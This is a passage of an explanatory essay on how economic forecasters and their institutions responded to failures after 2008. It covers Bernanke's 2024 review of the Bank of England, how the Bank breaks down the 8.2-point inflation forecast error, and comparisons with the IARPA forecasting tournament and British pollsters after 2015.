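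A second exercise, launched in December 2025, covers private markets, where investment funds lend directly to companies or buy them. It examines how these funds are connected to banks and to big investors such as insurers, how much they borrow, and how they value assets that are rarely traded. The Bank's chair calls it a world first. Unlike the American test, this kind of exercise captures how firms react to one another, but its results still depend on firms knowing, and honestly reporting, what they would do in a panic.

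### Who checks the forecasters?

George Osborne, the new chancellor, set up the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) in May 2010. Until then chancellors had the final say over the Treasury's forecasts, and he said he wanted to remove the temptation to fiddle the figures. The OBR now makes the official forecasts and publishes a regular review of its own errors. The reform changed who made the judgements, but the OBR kept using the Treasury's large model of estimated equations, largely unchanged. Its first forecasts, though independent, greatly overestimated growth over the next two years.

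The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) made political interference more visible. The UK government announced its tax cuts of September 2022 without an OBR forecast, which helped alarm investors. Parliament responded in 2024 with a law to ensure that the OBR can assess any very large change in taxes or spending.

The Bank of England's board, the Court of Directors, commissioned three reviews in 2012 after members of Parliament pressed it to examine the Bank's performance in the crisis. David Stockton, who had been the Fed's research director when the crisis began, reviewed the Bank's forecasts. He found that since the crisis they had repeatedly predicted too much growth and too little inflation, and had been slightly less accurate than those of outside forecasters. He recommended that the Bank study its errors more systematically. The Bank began to publish more of the judgements behind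 its forecasts.

In 2014 the Bank created an Independent Evaluation Office, which reports to the chair of the Court. The office reviewed the Bank's forecasts in 2015, found their record broadly similar to that of other forecasters, and again urged the Bank to learn more systematically from its mistakes. Two reviews in three years had given much the same advice, which suggests that the Bank had been slow to take it. The Bank later commissioned another review, by Ben Bernanke, after inflation surprised it. The evaluation office is part of the Bank, although it did criticise the Bank's horizon-scanning in 2025.

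The IMF's own evaluation office, which reports to the Fund's executive board, chose to investigate the Fund's work from 2004 to 2007. Its 2011 report was the harshest of these reviews. It found that the IMF had given few clear warnings and had often praised American and British finance. The evaluators blamed groupthink, poor sharing of information between departments, and a belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a financial crisis. Some staff had also felt that disagreeing could damage their careers. The evaluators criticised economists who treated models as the only valid tool, but most of their recommendations were for changing the institution, for example by rewarding candour and seeking out dissenting views.

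Culture is hard to measure, so nobody can easily tell whether those recommendations worked. A more concrete change came a few months earlier, in September 2010, when the IMF made its financial stability assessments compulsory for 25 countries and territories with important financial sectors. The assessments had been voluntary, and the United States had not completed one before the crisis.

### The reforms in 2026

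| Reform proposed | Adopted? | Where | Still in force in 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common stress test with published results | Yes, 2009 | United States | Yes, but looser |
| Power to reject a bank's capital plan for poor risk management | Yes, 2011 | United States | Largely dropped in 2019 |
| Separate capital requirements from stress-test results | No | United States | – |
| Regular stress test of the largest banks | Yes, 2014 | Britain | Yes, every two years since 2025 |
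| Committee with power over risks to the whole system | Yes, 2013 | Britain | Yes |
| Council able to put non-banks under Fed supervision | Yes, 2010 | United States | Yes, but it had released all four companies by 2018 |
| System-wide exercise including funds and insurers | Yes, completed 2024 | Britain | Yes, second one under way |
| Official forecasts made outside the Treasury | Yes, 2010 | Britain | Yes, strengthened in 2024 |
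| Office to evaluate the central bank's work | Yes, 2014 | Britain | Yes |
| Compulsory IMF assessments of financial stability | Yes, 2010 | Countries with important financial sectors | Yes |
| Monthly summary of economic risks for the Queen | No public record of it | Britain | – |

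## Did the reforms help when inflation rose after 2021?

In August 2021 the Bank of England forecast that UK inflation would peak at 4 per cent at the end of that year and return to about 2 per cent by the end of 2023. Instead it reached 11.1 per cent in October 2022. Inflation averaged 10.8 per cent over the last quarter of 2022, 8.2 percentage points above the forecast. From 2015 to 2019, the Bank's forecasts one or two years ahead had typically been off by 0.6 percentage points.

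Most of the reforms after 2008 helped little, because they had prepared economists for a banking crisis. A model with a financial accelerator can't predict a war or a jump in gas prices. But some reforms were meant to make central banks learn from their errors, and those should have helped with any kind of surprise.

### Bernanke's review

In July 2023 the Bank of England's Court of Directors announced that Ben Bernanke would review the Bank's forecasting. He and his team held about 60 interviews, and he sat in on the Monetary Policy Committee's meetings on interest rates. The team compared the Bank's forecasts since 2015 with those of six other central banks, including the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank.

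Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but so had those of other central banks and other British forecasters, by about as much. He thought unusually large errors were probably inevitable after the pandemic, the disruption of supply chains and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The forecasts would also have worsened together if all the forecasters had made the same mistake. Bernanke allowed for this, writing that any faults of method were shared by central banks in general.

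Bernanke's findings about the Bank's software and models were harsher. Some important software was out of date, and the staff were so busy producing the next forecast that they had neglected the models. Years of makeshift repairs had made it hard to produce alternative forecasts. COMPASS, the Bank's DSGE model, had "significant shortcomings". The staff usually started from the previous forecast and adjusted it slightly, and they used their judgement to cover up problems in the models. Bernanke feared that these habits made them slow to notice when the economy had changed.

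He made 12 recommendations, including that the Bank replace COMPASS or thoroughly rebuild it. He said the new system should allow rising prices to push up wages and rising wages to push up prices, and should not assume that people always expect inflation to return to its target. He also called for detailed models of energy, housing and finance, so the Bank's modelling of finance still needed work 16 years after Lehman Brothers failed.

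Bernanke also wanted the Bank to drop its fan charts, which show a forecast as a shaded band that widens into the future. He thought they had weak foundations and that the public ignored them. He recommended replacing them with scenarios, such as one in which energy prices are 20 per cent higher than the forecast assumed.

### What the review left out

In *The Bernanke Review*, Aikman and Barwell collected responses from 29 economists and commentators who follow the Bank closely, many of them former staff or committee members. Barwell highlighted Bernanke's remark that the Bank no longer used COMPASS to predict how a change in interest rates would affect the economy, the kind of question economists had developed DSGE models largely to answer. The remark makes it hard to blame the inflation errors on DSGE theory, since COMPASS had so little influence on the forecast.

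Chris Giles of the Financial Times complained that Bernanke had not asked how the Bank's managers and directors let its models get into such a bad state. Kate Barker, who left the Monetary Policy Committee in 2010, was surprised that some of the problems she remembered remained. Two earlier reviews had urged the Bank to learn from its errors more systematically.

Sushil Wadhwani, another former committee member, thought Bernanke had been too lenient with the Bank. Several economists had warned of higher inflation as early as November 2020, because the money supply was growing very fast and vaccines would soon let people spend normally. If there is 15 per cent more money than before and people go back to spending it at the usual rate, total spending must rise by 15 per cent. Output can't grow that much, so prices will go up. The argument was worth considering, but Wadhwani's account, like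 Bezemer's survey of those who predicted 2008, named only the people who had been right. He didn't count how often money had grown fast without high inflation following.

His complaint about wages is stronger. He wrote that the Bank's model of wages used data only from the last 30 years, a period of mostly low inflation. David Hendry and John Muellbauer, of Oxford University, recalled challenging the Bank to test its model on the 1970s, when a war and a jump in fuel prices led to high inflation. By their account, the Bank answered that the period was not relevant. Before 2008, American modellers similarly relied on data from decades without a severe financial crisis.

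According to the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting*, the Bank at first thought the rise in inflation would be temporary, probably because it was too confident that expectations were anchored. Expectations are anchored when firms and workers believe that inflation will soon return to its target, so they ignore a temporary rise when they set prices and wages. Someone who has studied only years of low inflation will easily believe that expectations are anchored.

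DeAnne Julius, a founding member of the committee, doubted that a better model would have helped much. Some other central banks presumably had newer or different types of models, and they had missed the inflation too. Her argument is good for the peak, which depended heavily on events nobody had foreseen. It is weaker for the years afterwards, when everyone knew about those events.

Many of the responses defended fan charts. Charles Goodhart of the London School of Economics pointed out that the number of possible scenarios is huge, so choosing a few is even more arbitrary than drawing a fan. Aikman worried about accountability, because nobody can score a scenario that has no probability attached. If a fan chart gives inflation a 90 per cent chance of staying inside a band, anyone can later count how often it did.

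The committee also needs probabilities to set interest rates. Suppose inflation will most likely be 2 per cent, with a one-in-four chance that it will be 6. The average, weighted by probability, is 3 per cent, which calls for higher interest rates than a forecast of 2. A scenario in which inflation reaches 6 per cent shows the danger but not its probability. Shamik Dhar, chief economist of BNY Mellon Investment Management, had a sensible solution that his firm already used, which was to assign each scenario a probability and combine the scenarios into a fan chart.

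### How the Bank divides up an error

The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 recommendations, including one to trace large forecast errors to their sources. The Bank published its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) in January, along with the data and computer code, so that outsiders could check much of the analysis. Giles had wrongly predicted that the Bank would trace its errors only in private.

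A forecast can fail because the data were wrong, because it took the wrong path for something such as gas prices as given, or because something unexpected happened later. It can also fail because of the model or the forecasters' judgement. The Bank's staff try to remove the other causes so that they can see the faults of their own methods:

1. They compare the Bank's forecasts with those of rival models, which they give only the data available at the time. They judge the results against official figures published three years later, where these exist. For output, the choice of figures matters a great deal. Since August 2021 the typical error in estimating growth over the year to the current quarter has been 0.5 of a point against the first figures and 1.4 against the later ones. Statisticians don't revise consumer price inflation.
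2. They go back to the original forecast and replace its assumptions about energy prices, interest rates, the exchange rate and so on with what actually happened. Then they run the model again.
3. They estimate the effect of other events that came after the forecast. The comparison with rival models helps here too, because the same events hit every forecast.
4. They examine what is left. It may come from a fault in the model or in someone's judgement, but it may also come from an event that nobody has identified.

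The second step splits the error in two:

actual − forecast = (rerun − forecast) + (actual − rerun)

The first bracket is the part due to wrong assumptions, and the second is the remainder. Abiry, Hurley and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from forecast errors*, did this for the August 2021 forecast with the latest version of COMPASS. The forecast for the last quarter of 2022 was about 2.6 per cent. With the actual paths for energy prices and the other assumptions, the figure rises to about 8.3 per cent. Inflation was 10.8 per cent, so

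8.2 = 5.7 + 2.5.

The Bank's main report adds the staff's own estimate of how strongly world prices affected Britain, and so leaves a smaller remainder:

| Source of the 8.2-point error | Main report | COMPASS alone |
|---|---|---|
| Energy prices | about 4 | 3.9 |
| Other world prices, usual effect | almost 1 | 1.9 |
| Other world prices, extra effect | up to 2 | – |
| Weaker pound | not given separately | 0.4 |
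| Other assumptions, combined | not given separately | −0.5 |
| Remainder | a little over 1 | 2.5 |

The remainder in the main report is what is left after subtracting the three figures above it, so it is only approximate. The forecast error would also have been larger if the Bank had not raised interest rates by more than expected. In August 2021 financial markets expected a rise of 0.45 percentage points, but the Bank raised its rate by 5.15 points between December 2021 and September 2023, which held inflation down somewhat.

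### How the method could excuse a bad model

The size of each part depends on the model used to divide the error. Abiry and colleagues used a version of COMPASS that the Bank adopted in 2025, after improving its treatment of energy in response to this episode. Suppose the 2021 models would have added only 3 points to inflation for the same rise in energy prices. Then a forecaster who knew the gas price in advance would still have underpredicted inflation by 0.9 points because the model was faulty. The newer model would attribute those 0.9 points to the surprise in energy prices, and so to bad luck.

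The choice of model can greatly change how much of the error is attributed to other world prices. When the staff used the models of 2021, the unexpected rise in these prices accounted for almost 1 point of the error. In the revised COMPASS, world prices account for about twice as much. Running the old forecast through the old models is the better test of those models, so the staff should publish the full breakdown of the error on that basis.

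A review can also attribute a model's faults to outside events. The Bank's staff think world prices fed into British prices faster and more fully than their usual assumptions allowed, which added as much as 2 points. The report counts this as an effect of "global factors", but the price rises abroad had already been counted at their usual strength. The extra points measure how far the Bank had underestimated the effect of those rises in Britain, which is a fault in its assumptions, even if an understandable one.

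The Bank's staff had also forecast those world prices, and had to raise the forecast repeatedly in 2021 and 2022. One could therefore excuse the Bank only for the 4 points due to energy, which financial markets had not foreseen either, and attribute the other 4 to its own forecasts and models, compared with little more than 1 in the main report. This is probably too harsh, since higher energy prices and the reopening of economies after the pandemic caused part of the rise in world prices. But the Bank's share of the error depends heavily on whether errors in forecasting world prices count against it.

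A model may also be biased towards foreign causes. Abiry and colleagues note that COMPASS attributes only a small part of the inflation after the pandemic to demand within Britain, whereas recent research has found that strong demand was a major cause in rich countries. If that research is right about Britain, COMPASS may attribute inflation that began at home to foreign causes. They acknowledge this problem and recommend using several different models to break down the same error.

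### Why inflation stayed high

The same method attributes much more of the error to the Bank's models once inflation had passed its peak. For forecasts made since August 2021, inflation two years later was on average nearly 2 percentage points higher than the Bank had expected, and wage growth nearly 3 points higher. Wrong assumptions explain little of this. In several of these forecasts, the Bank had assumed that energy prices would stay higher than they did. If inflation is 2 points above a forecast when cheaper energy should have put it 1 point below, the method attributes a 3-point error to the model, which is larger than the raw error.

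The Bank of England's staff think much of inflation's unexpected persistence came from second-round effects, in which workers ask for higher pay to make up for rising prices and firms raise prices again to cover their wage bills. Using a British version of a model that Bernanke had built with Olivier Blanchard, the staff estimated that these effects were adding nearly 1 percentage point to inflation in late 2023. They also considered lasting changes, such as workers becoming less willing to accept a fall in the buying power of their pay, but could not establish whether these had happened.

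In a separate test of forecasts from 2011 to 2024, Bank researchers found that inflation two to three years ahead tended to exceed the forecast when the Bank predicted fast wage growth. This suggests that the forecasts probably understated the effect of wages on prices. The staff warn that the result can change a lot with the choice of years. The evidence on persistence is also limited, because only five of the forecasts made since August 2021 were old enough to be judged three years ahead.

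### As accurate as the alternatives

The Bank's staff concluded that its forecasts had been at least as accurate as the alternatives over the past decade. The table shows each alternative's typical error in forecasting inflation from 2015 to 2025, divided by the Bank's, so a figure above 1 means the Bank's forecasts were more accurate.

| Rival forecast of inflation | One year ahead | Two years ahead | Three years ahead |
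|---|---|---|---|
| Formula using only past inflation | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Bayesian vector autoregression | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Revised COMPASS without judgement | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Average of outside forecasters | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The conclusion is broadly right, but it doesn't show that the Bank forecast well. The Bank's models, staff and committee together forecast inflation two years ahead no better than a formula that uses only past inflation. COMPASS did slightly better than the Bank, but the staff tested a version they had improved after seeing what happened. For unemployment one year ahead, the simple formula's typical error was a fifth smaller than the Bank's.

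Coroneo (2025), an outside economist, also found in *Forecasting for monetary policy* that the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate compared with common benchmarks, despite their large recent errors. Sweden's central bank, the Riksbank, had compared its forecasts for 2021 and 2022 with those of private forecasters and, according to Abiry and colleagues, found its own at least as accurate. These comparisons show whether a central bank did worse than others, but they can't detect a mistake that everyone made.

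To find a shared mistake, a reviewer has to look for a method that would have done better. Jennifer Castle, Jurgen Doornik and David Hendry tried one that uses a run of errors in the same direction to adjust the next forecast. They found that it could have beaten the Bank's inflation forecasts after the pandemic. Abiry and colleagues describe this method as a possible addition to their tools, but the Bank did not include it among the alternatives tested in its report. The staff's conclusion that no readily available alternative was systematically better therefore applies only to the methods they tested.

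They also judged only the central forecast, and did not check whether the Bank had given sensible probabilities to outcomes far from it. Misjudging those probabilities was one of forecasters' worst mistakes in 2008.

### COMPASS survives

In its first response to Bernanke, the Bank said it was considering both a rebuilt COMPASS and a new, looser model, closer to the one the Federal Reserve uses. Hendry and Muellbauer wanted the looser type, in which modellers can add a banking or housing sector without deriving every equation from people's choices. As of January 2026, COMPASS was still the central framework for the Bank's forecasts, and the Bank had been using a revised version since February 2025.

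The new version handles energy better. It also draws on research done since 2008 by including two kinds of household, one that plans ahead and one that follows rules of thumb. The Bank's staff still list the labour market, inflation expectations and the links between wages and prices as future work, and these are the parts they most need in order to explain why inflation persisted. The main forecasting models are also still linear, so they can't represent people behaving differently once inflation gets very high.

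COMPASS plays a smaller role in the forecast than the term "central framework" suggests. Purely statistical models supply the first two quarters of each forecast, or the first three for inflation. An add-on model produces the unemployment forecast, and several others produce the forecast for wage growth. The staff and the committee then apply their own judgement. The continued use of COMPASS is therefore only weak evidence that a DSGE model forecasts well.

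The Bank changed how it uses forecasts more than it changed the model. The published forecast used to represent the committee's "best collective judgement", and is now a baseline that a majority considers reasonable. Staff also prepare scenarios more regularly. In 2025 these included two in which inflation proved more persistent than expected.

The Bank's record on unemployment is a reason to doubt that publishing errors is enough to correct them. In 2015 its evaluation office found that the Bank's unemployment forecasts had tended to be too high. In the 2026 report, which covers the following ten years, staff found that this had continued at every horizon they examined.

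## How does blame after a surprise change a forecasting profession?

Blame for 2008 gave the Bank of England an evaluation office, but that office did not cure the bias in its unemployment forecasts.

American intelligence agencies had a worse experience. After the September 2001 attacks, critics said the agencies had failed to connect scattered pieces of evidence. When no weapons of mass destruction turned up in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, critics said the agencies had connected too many pieces. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, call this "accountability ping-pong". They argue it changes how readily an agency gives warnings without making its analysts better at telling real threats from false ones.

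Suppose an agency watches 100 countries, 10 of which are about to have a revolution. It warns about 8 of those 10, but also about 30 countries that stay calm. Critics attack the false alarms, so the agency demands stronger evidence before warning. It now raises only 6 false alarms but catches only 4 revolutions. Its analysts have the same skill as before. If they had become better at forecasting, they might still catch 8 revolutions with only 15 false alarms.

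Tetlock and Mellers, both psychologists, also expect an agency in this position to obscure its track record so that critics have less to attack, and to create offices that do little beyond displaying good intentions. Reforms can also create new problems. After 2001, intelligence agencies came under pressure to share more data, and in 2010 a soldier in Iraq leaked thousands of confidential documents copied from a shared network. Critics had earlier faulted the Central Intelligence Agency for staying off that network.

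### What people remember after a surprise

Hindsight bias is the belief that an event was more predictable than it seemed beforehand. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, two psychologists asked people how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Afterwards, they asked them to recall their answers. People who had thought the meeting unlikely remembered having thought it likely, according to *Looking Backward And Forward* (Bernstein, 2016).

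Hindsight bias affects forecasters as well as their critics. Goodwin (2010), in *Why Hindsight Can Damage Foresight*, describes a study of entrepreneurs whose ventures had failed. Their median estimate of the chance of success was 80 per cent at the start, but they later remembered it as 50 per cent. A forecaster who remembers having had doubts will see less need to change her methods.

Hindsight bias is real but often small. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, so knowing the outcome explained about 3 per cent of the variation in people's answers. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to reproduce a classic study from 1975. One succeeded, with 890 participants, and two failed. Hindsight bias can therefore explain only some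 of the anger at economists after 2008.

Roese and Vohs (2012) write in *Hindsight Bias* that using today's knowledge to plan for the future is ordinary learning, but using it to judge someone who didn't have it is an error. They also warn that a satisfying explanation of a surprise leads people to fix on one cause and neglect others.

Simon Potter's review of the New York Fed's errors may have suffered from this. In *Models only get you so far* (Potter, 2019), he recalls that short-term interest rates rose above long-term rates in 2006–07, a well-known warning of recession that had given only one false alarm in the United States since the Second World War. The staff spent much of their time arguing about whether the warning was still reliable. Potter left the argument out of his 2011 review because, after so deep a recession, it seemed "a little silly". But a reviewer who wants to know why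 forecasters set a warning aside should examine that kind of argument closely.

### How experts explain a failed forecast

In the mid-1980s, American liberals feared that President Reagan was driving the Soviet Union back towards Stalinism, while conservatives thought the Soviet system would never change. Neither side expected Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock recalls that almost everyone still felt vindicated afterwards. Conservatives, for instance, said that American pressure had forced the Soviets to reform.

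Tetlock later studied such reactions systematically. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 people who made a living partly by commenting on politics or economics. In related work from the 1990s, experts who said they were at least 80 per cent confident were right only 45 per cent of the time.

He also measured how much they changed their minds. Before the outcome, an expert stated how confident she was in her own view of a country, how likely an event would be if that view was right, and how likely it would be if a rival view was right. Suppose she is 80 per cent sure of her view, which gives the event a 20 per cent chance, while the rival view gives it 60 per cent. If the event happens, her confidence should fall to

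0.8 × 0.2 / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.57.

Experts whose forecasts had failed revised their beliefs much less than their own estimates implied they should, especially those who explained most things with one big idea. They said that the conditions for the forecast had not been met, an outside shock had intervened, their prediction had nearly come true or soon would, or nobody can predict such things. Some said they had made the right mistake, because the opposite error would have been worse.

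Any of these defences can be correct in a particular case, but they are suspect because experts used them far more when they had been wrong. Forecasters rarely say that a correct forecast nearly failed. Economists showed some of the same asymmetry. Before 2008 many credited the Great Moderation to better policy, and afterwards many described the crisis as a shock that no model could have predicted.

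Tetlock studied individuals, most of them talking about politics. A profession can do things an individual can't, such as setting up a committee or hiring different people.

### Five responses to blame

Economists and the institutions around them responded to blame in five main ways. Each can be a way of learning or a way of avoiding it:

| Response | Evidence of learning | Evidence of self-protection |
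|---|---|---|
| Share the blame widely | Each institution names its own error and who will correct it | Everyone was at fault, so nobody has to act |
| Say the event was unforecastable | Forecasters say in advance what they can predict, and publish their scores | The limit appears only after the failure |
| Add the missing piece to the old model | The model forecasts events its builders had not seen | The model explains only the last crisis |
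| Create a new body beside the old ones | It has power, or the old bodies change what they do | It writes reports and nothing else changes |
| Found a rival institution outside | It publishes forecasts that could fail, and some beat the established ones | It relies on having been right once |

Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, blamed bankers, regulators, the Federal Reserve, politicians, journalists, mortgage lenders and estate agents for the 2008 crisis before turning to economists. Such a long list is not evasive in itself, because all of them had contributed. But the British Academy called the failure collective without giving anyone a task. The International Monetary Fund's evaluators did better, because they named their own institution's faults and recommended changes.

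The claim that nobody could have forecast the crisis mostly came after it. It is hard to reconcile with Robert Lucas's confidence in 2003 that economists knew how to prevent depressions. Paul Krugman offered a better defence in *Economics in the crisis* (2012). He argued that large disruptions ruin everyone's forecasts, so people should compare economists with others who claim to understand the economy, such as experienced businessmen. The Blue Chip panel's errors support him, since business economists did no better than the models in 2007.

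The economist Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, rejects the idea that crises are unpredictable in principle, though he thinks economists have made few breakthroughs. Some evidence supports him. In *Predictable Financial Crises* (2022), Robin Greenwood and colleagues found that when credit and asset prices had both grown fast for three years, a country had about a 40 per cent chance of a financial crisis within the next three, compared with about 7 per cent in normal times. A regulator could act on such odds without knowing the date, and anyone could check them against later crises in many countries. The International Monetary Fund has also published estimates of how bad growth could be in the worst 5 per cent of cases. Economists learned something when they replaced the claim that crises can't be predicted with odds like these.

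Krugman thought in 2018 that the basic theory was sound. He compared economists to Britain's Met Office, which had failed to forecast the great storm of 1987, and called both cases "a failure of observation rather than a fundamental failure of concept", as World Finance reports. On this view, economists only needed to add what they had failed to observe. The New York Fed's model with financial frictions then correctly forecast a slow recovery. But the inflation after 2021 exposed different gaps, and the Bank of England improved its model's treatment of energy only afterwards. Economists learned from each surprise, but the changes they made mainly protect against a repeat of the last one.

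The new bodies had mixed results. Britain's Financial Policy Committee has used its powers over banks, while America's council of regulators has hardly been able to use its strongest power. At the New York Fed, Potter described a forecasting tournament for staff and a new team to promote critical thinking. He gave no results from either, so we can't tell from his account whether they improved the bank's judgement.

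Outsiders learned after the crisis. They founded research institutes and networks, and the builders of agent-based models published comparisons in which standard models could have done better than theirs. But Smith points out that some of those who said crises were easy to foresee later predicted new ones that didn't come. They had treated the incumbents' failure as stronger evidence for their own methods than it was.

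Rivals also struggled to get economists to read their work. *The Superiority of Economists* (Fourcade, Ollion and Algan, 2015) cites a 1997 count in which 81 per cent of references in economics journals were to other work in economics, compared with within-field shares of 52 to 59 per cent in sociology, anthropology and political science. From 2000 to 2009, the share of references going to top economics journals in the leading American political science journal was more than five times the share going to top political science journals in the leading economics journal. Such insularity would slow the uptake of alternatives regardless of their quality.

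### Did economists lose standing?

Philip Mirowski, a historian of economics, thinks economists hardly suffered. In *Mumbo Jumble*, an extract from his 2013 book on the crisis, he argues that economists had close ties to the banks and the Federal Reserve, so when governments rescued the banks, they sheltered economists too. He also argues that as universities became more commercial, they had come to depend on economists. He adds that economists saw little wrong with conflicts of interest, and that well-funded misinformation confused the public about who was to blame. He admits that his evidence for the link between economists' rise and the commercialisation of universities is circumstantial.

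The pay figures fit his account. Fourcade and colleagues report that economics teachers at American universities earned $103,000 on average in 2012, against $76,000 for sociologists, and that economists' pay had improved noticeably over two decades. They think the crisis increased demand for economists' expertise, as the depression of the 1930s and the recessions of the early 1980s had. But most academic economists study subjects such as schools, taxes or trade, and never forecast a recession. Better evidence would compare the careers of macroeconomists who missed the crisis with the careers of those who warned of it.

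A few well-known cases suggest that being right or wrong about the crisis had little effect on insiders' careers. The Senate confirmed Ben Bernanke for a second term at the Federal Reserve in 2010, and he won a Nobel prize in 2022 for his research on banks and crises. Olivier Blanchard, who had written in August 2008 that the state of macroeconomics was good, was the International Monetary Fund's chief economist until 2015. Nicholas Macpherson ran the British Treasury until 2016, when he admitted that economists had failed to spot the build-up of risk, as Pettifor (2017) recalls in *I was one of the only economists who predicted the 2008 recession*. Among insiders who had given warnings, Raghuram Rajan became governor of India's central bank and Robert Shiller shared a Nobel prize, both in 2013.

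Economists lost some influence. Fortune's *It's hard out here for an economist* (2010) noted that many prominent economists had no part in drafting the main US financial reform law. In 2013, Lawrence Summers withdrew from consideration for Federal Reserve chair after several senators opposed him, partly because he had supported deregulation in the 1990s. Noahpinion's *Twilight of the economists?* argues that macroeconomics lost much of its public prestige, in large part because of the crisis.

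The American Economic Association also adopted ethical guidelines in response to the documentary *Inside Job* (2010), which embarrassed several prominent economists over payments from the financial industry. The association's journals now require authors to disclose large payments from interested parties, so Mirowski is a little unfair to call the guidelines "non-binding platitudes". However, the disclosure rule does not address forecasts.

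Sacking forecasters for missing the 2008 crisis might not have helped. Friedman (2025), in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*, points out that when a general loses a battle he expected to win, it is hard to tell bad judgement from bad luck. If he correctly gives himself a 70 per cent chance each time, he will still lose about 30 battles in 100. Only a long record would show whether he is overconfident. If a profession punishes single failures, its members learn to hedge. It has to keep score to distinguish good forecasters from lucky ones.

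### American intelligence after Iraq

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the agencies had been wrong in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons. According to Potter, the controversy led the agencies' research arm, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), to look for ways to make forecasts more accurate and precise. IARPA began a four-year forecasting tournament in 2011.

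IARPA set questions with a deadline and a clear answer, such as whether a named leader would leave office by a certain date. Competing research teams submitted probabilities and updated them as news arrived. IARPA scored them with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

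Tetlock's team recruited volunteers online from outside the agencies, selected those who did consistently well, and combined their forecasts. Each volunteer knows only part of the relevant information, so an average of their answers tends to be too cautious. The team therefore made the combined forecast more extreme, so that 70 per cent became 85. This is risky because a forecast of 85 per cent scores 0.02 when it is right and 0.72 when it is wrong, and lower scores are better. The adjustment improves the average score only if the events forecast at 70 per cent happen more than about 78 per cent of the time.

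Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* that the team beat the official control group by 60 per cent in the first year and 78 per cent in the second. This is strong evidence that the method works on the kind of question IARPA asked.

Nobody outside the agencies can tell whether their own forecasts improved. Tetlock and Mellers wrote in 2011 that no one knew how accurate the agencies were, so there is no earlier record for comparison. The agencies ran an internal prediction market, in which analysts bet on events, but closed it in 2020. In a class recorded by Edge (2015), Tetlock said that tournaments were still at an early stage as a way of improving policy debate.

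Most of the questions also had answers within about a year, whereas the agencies' error on Iraq concerned a secret that analysts had misjudged for much longer. Potter adds that the Brier score treats a missed recession as no worse than a false alarm, and that forecasting whether a recession will happen leaves out its depth. A central bank would care a great deal about both the type of error and the depth of the recession.

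### British pollsters after 2015

The final polls before the UK general election of May 2015 showed the Conservatives and Labour about level, but the Conservatives won by 6.5 percentage points in Great Britain. The pollsters' trade bodies asked a panel of academics, led by Patrick Sturgis of the University of Southampton, to find out why the polls had been wrong. The panel reported in March 2016.

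The panel tested several explanations against the pollsters' data. It ruled out problems with postal votes and question wording, and found that a late swing to the Conservatives could account for at most a small part of the error. The main cause was unrepresentative samples, with too many Labour voters and too few Conservatives. Two academic surveys that chose people at random and kept trying to reach them showed the Conservatives clearly ahead.

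The pollsters had weighted their samples to match the population on traits such as age, sex and region, but this weighting can't correct for unrepresentative samples within those groups. Suppose young people who follow politics favour Labour by 60 to 30, while other young people split evenly. A poll that reaches only the first group can include the right proportion of young people and still overestimate Labour's support.

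The panel could therefore explain the error and point to a better method. But random samples are slow and expensive, and newspapers want a poll within days. Pollsters changed how they recruited and weighted people, and several also changed how they estimated who would vote. The table gives approximate averages for the final polls.

| Election | Lead in the final polls | Actual lead | Error in the lead |
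|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Level | Conservatives by 6.5 points | 6.5 |
| 2017 | Conservatives by 8 | Conservatives by 2.5 | 5.5 |
| 2019 | Conservatives by 10 | Conservatives by 12 | 2 |
| 2024 | Labour by 17 | Labour by 10 | 7 |

In 2017 some of the new turnout adjustments made the polls less accurate, because they cut Labour's share when the polls no longer overstated it. Pollsters who had been wrong in one direction overcorrected in the other, which resembles the ping-pong that Tetlock and Mellers describe. The polls of 2019 were good, but by 2024 the error in the lead was as large as in 2015, so the independent reviewers' correct diagnosis did not bring a lasting improvement.

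### Which conditions seem to matter?

| | Macroeconomic forecasting | American intelligence | British polling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent scoring | Yes for growth and inflation, no for crises | Yes, within the tournament | Only at elections |
| Someone responsible for the fix | At some central banks | IARPA, for the tournament | Each firm, for its own polls |
| Outside reviewer | Yes, at the Bank of England | Yes, a presidential commission | Yes, an academic panel |
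| Better method available | None that wins consistently | Yes, combined and adjusted forecasts | Yes, but slow and expensive |
| Later accuracy | Good on the recovery, bad on inflation | Better in the tournament, unknown in the agencies | Better in 2019, bad in 2024 |

All three professions had outside reviewers, so outside review alone does not seem to be enough to improve forecasting. The clearest improvement came in the tournament, where forecasters had a score, a sponsor who wanted a better one, and a method that improved it. Pollsters had a better method but could not afford to use it for every poll. Economists often scored their ordinary forecasts, but those scores were little guide to how well they could forecast crises, and for much of the period they had no clearly better method to switch to.

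This comparison is weak evidence. The four conditions can combine in 16 ways, and three professions can show only a few of them. All three became famous for a failure, so the comparison leaves out professions that improved without attracting attention. Their tasks also differ in difficulty. An election after a stable campaign is easier to forecast than inflation during a war, so a profession may seem to have learned when it only had an easier year.

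Weather forecasters and racetrack handicappers provide some independent support for frequent scoring. Tetlock and Mellers name them as two of the few groups whose confidence matches their accuracy. When weather forecasters give a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 70 per cent of the time. Both groups find out quickly and often whether they were right. But their problems may also be more regular than those of economists or spies, and scoring can't change that.

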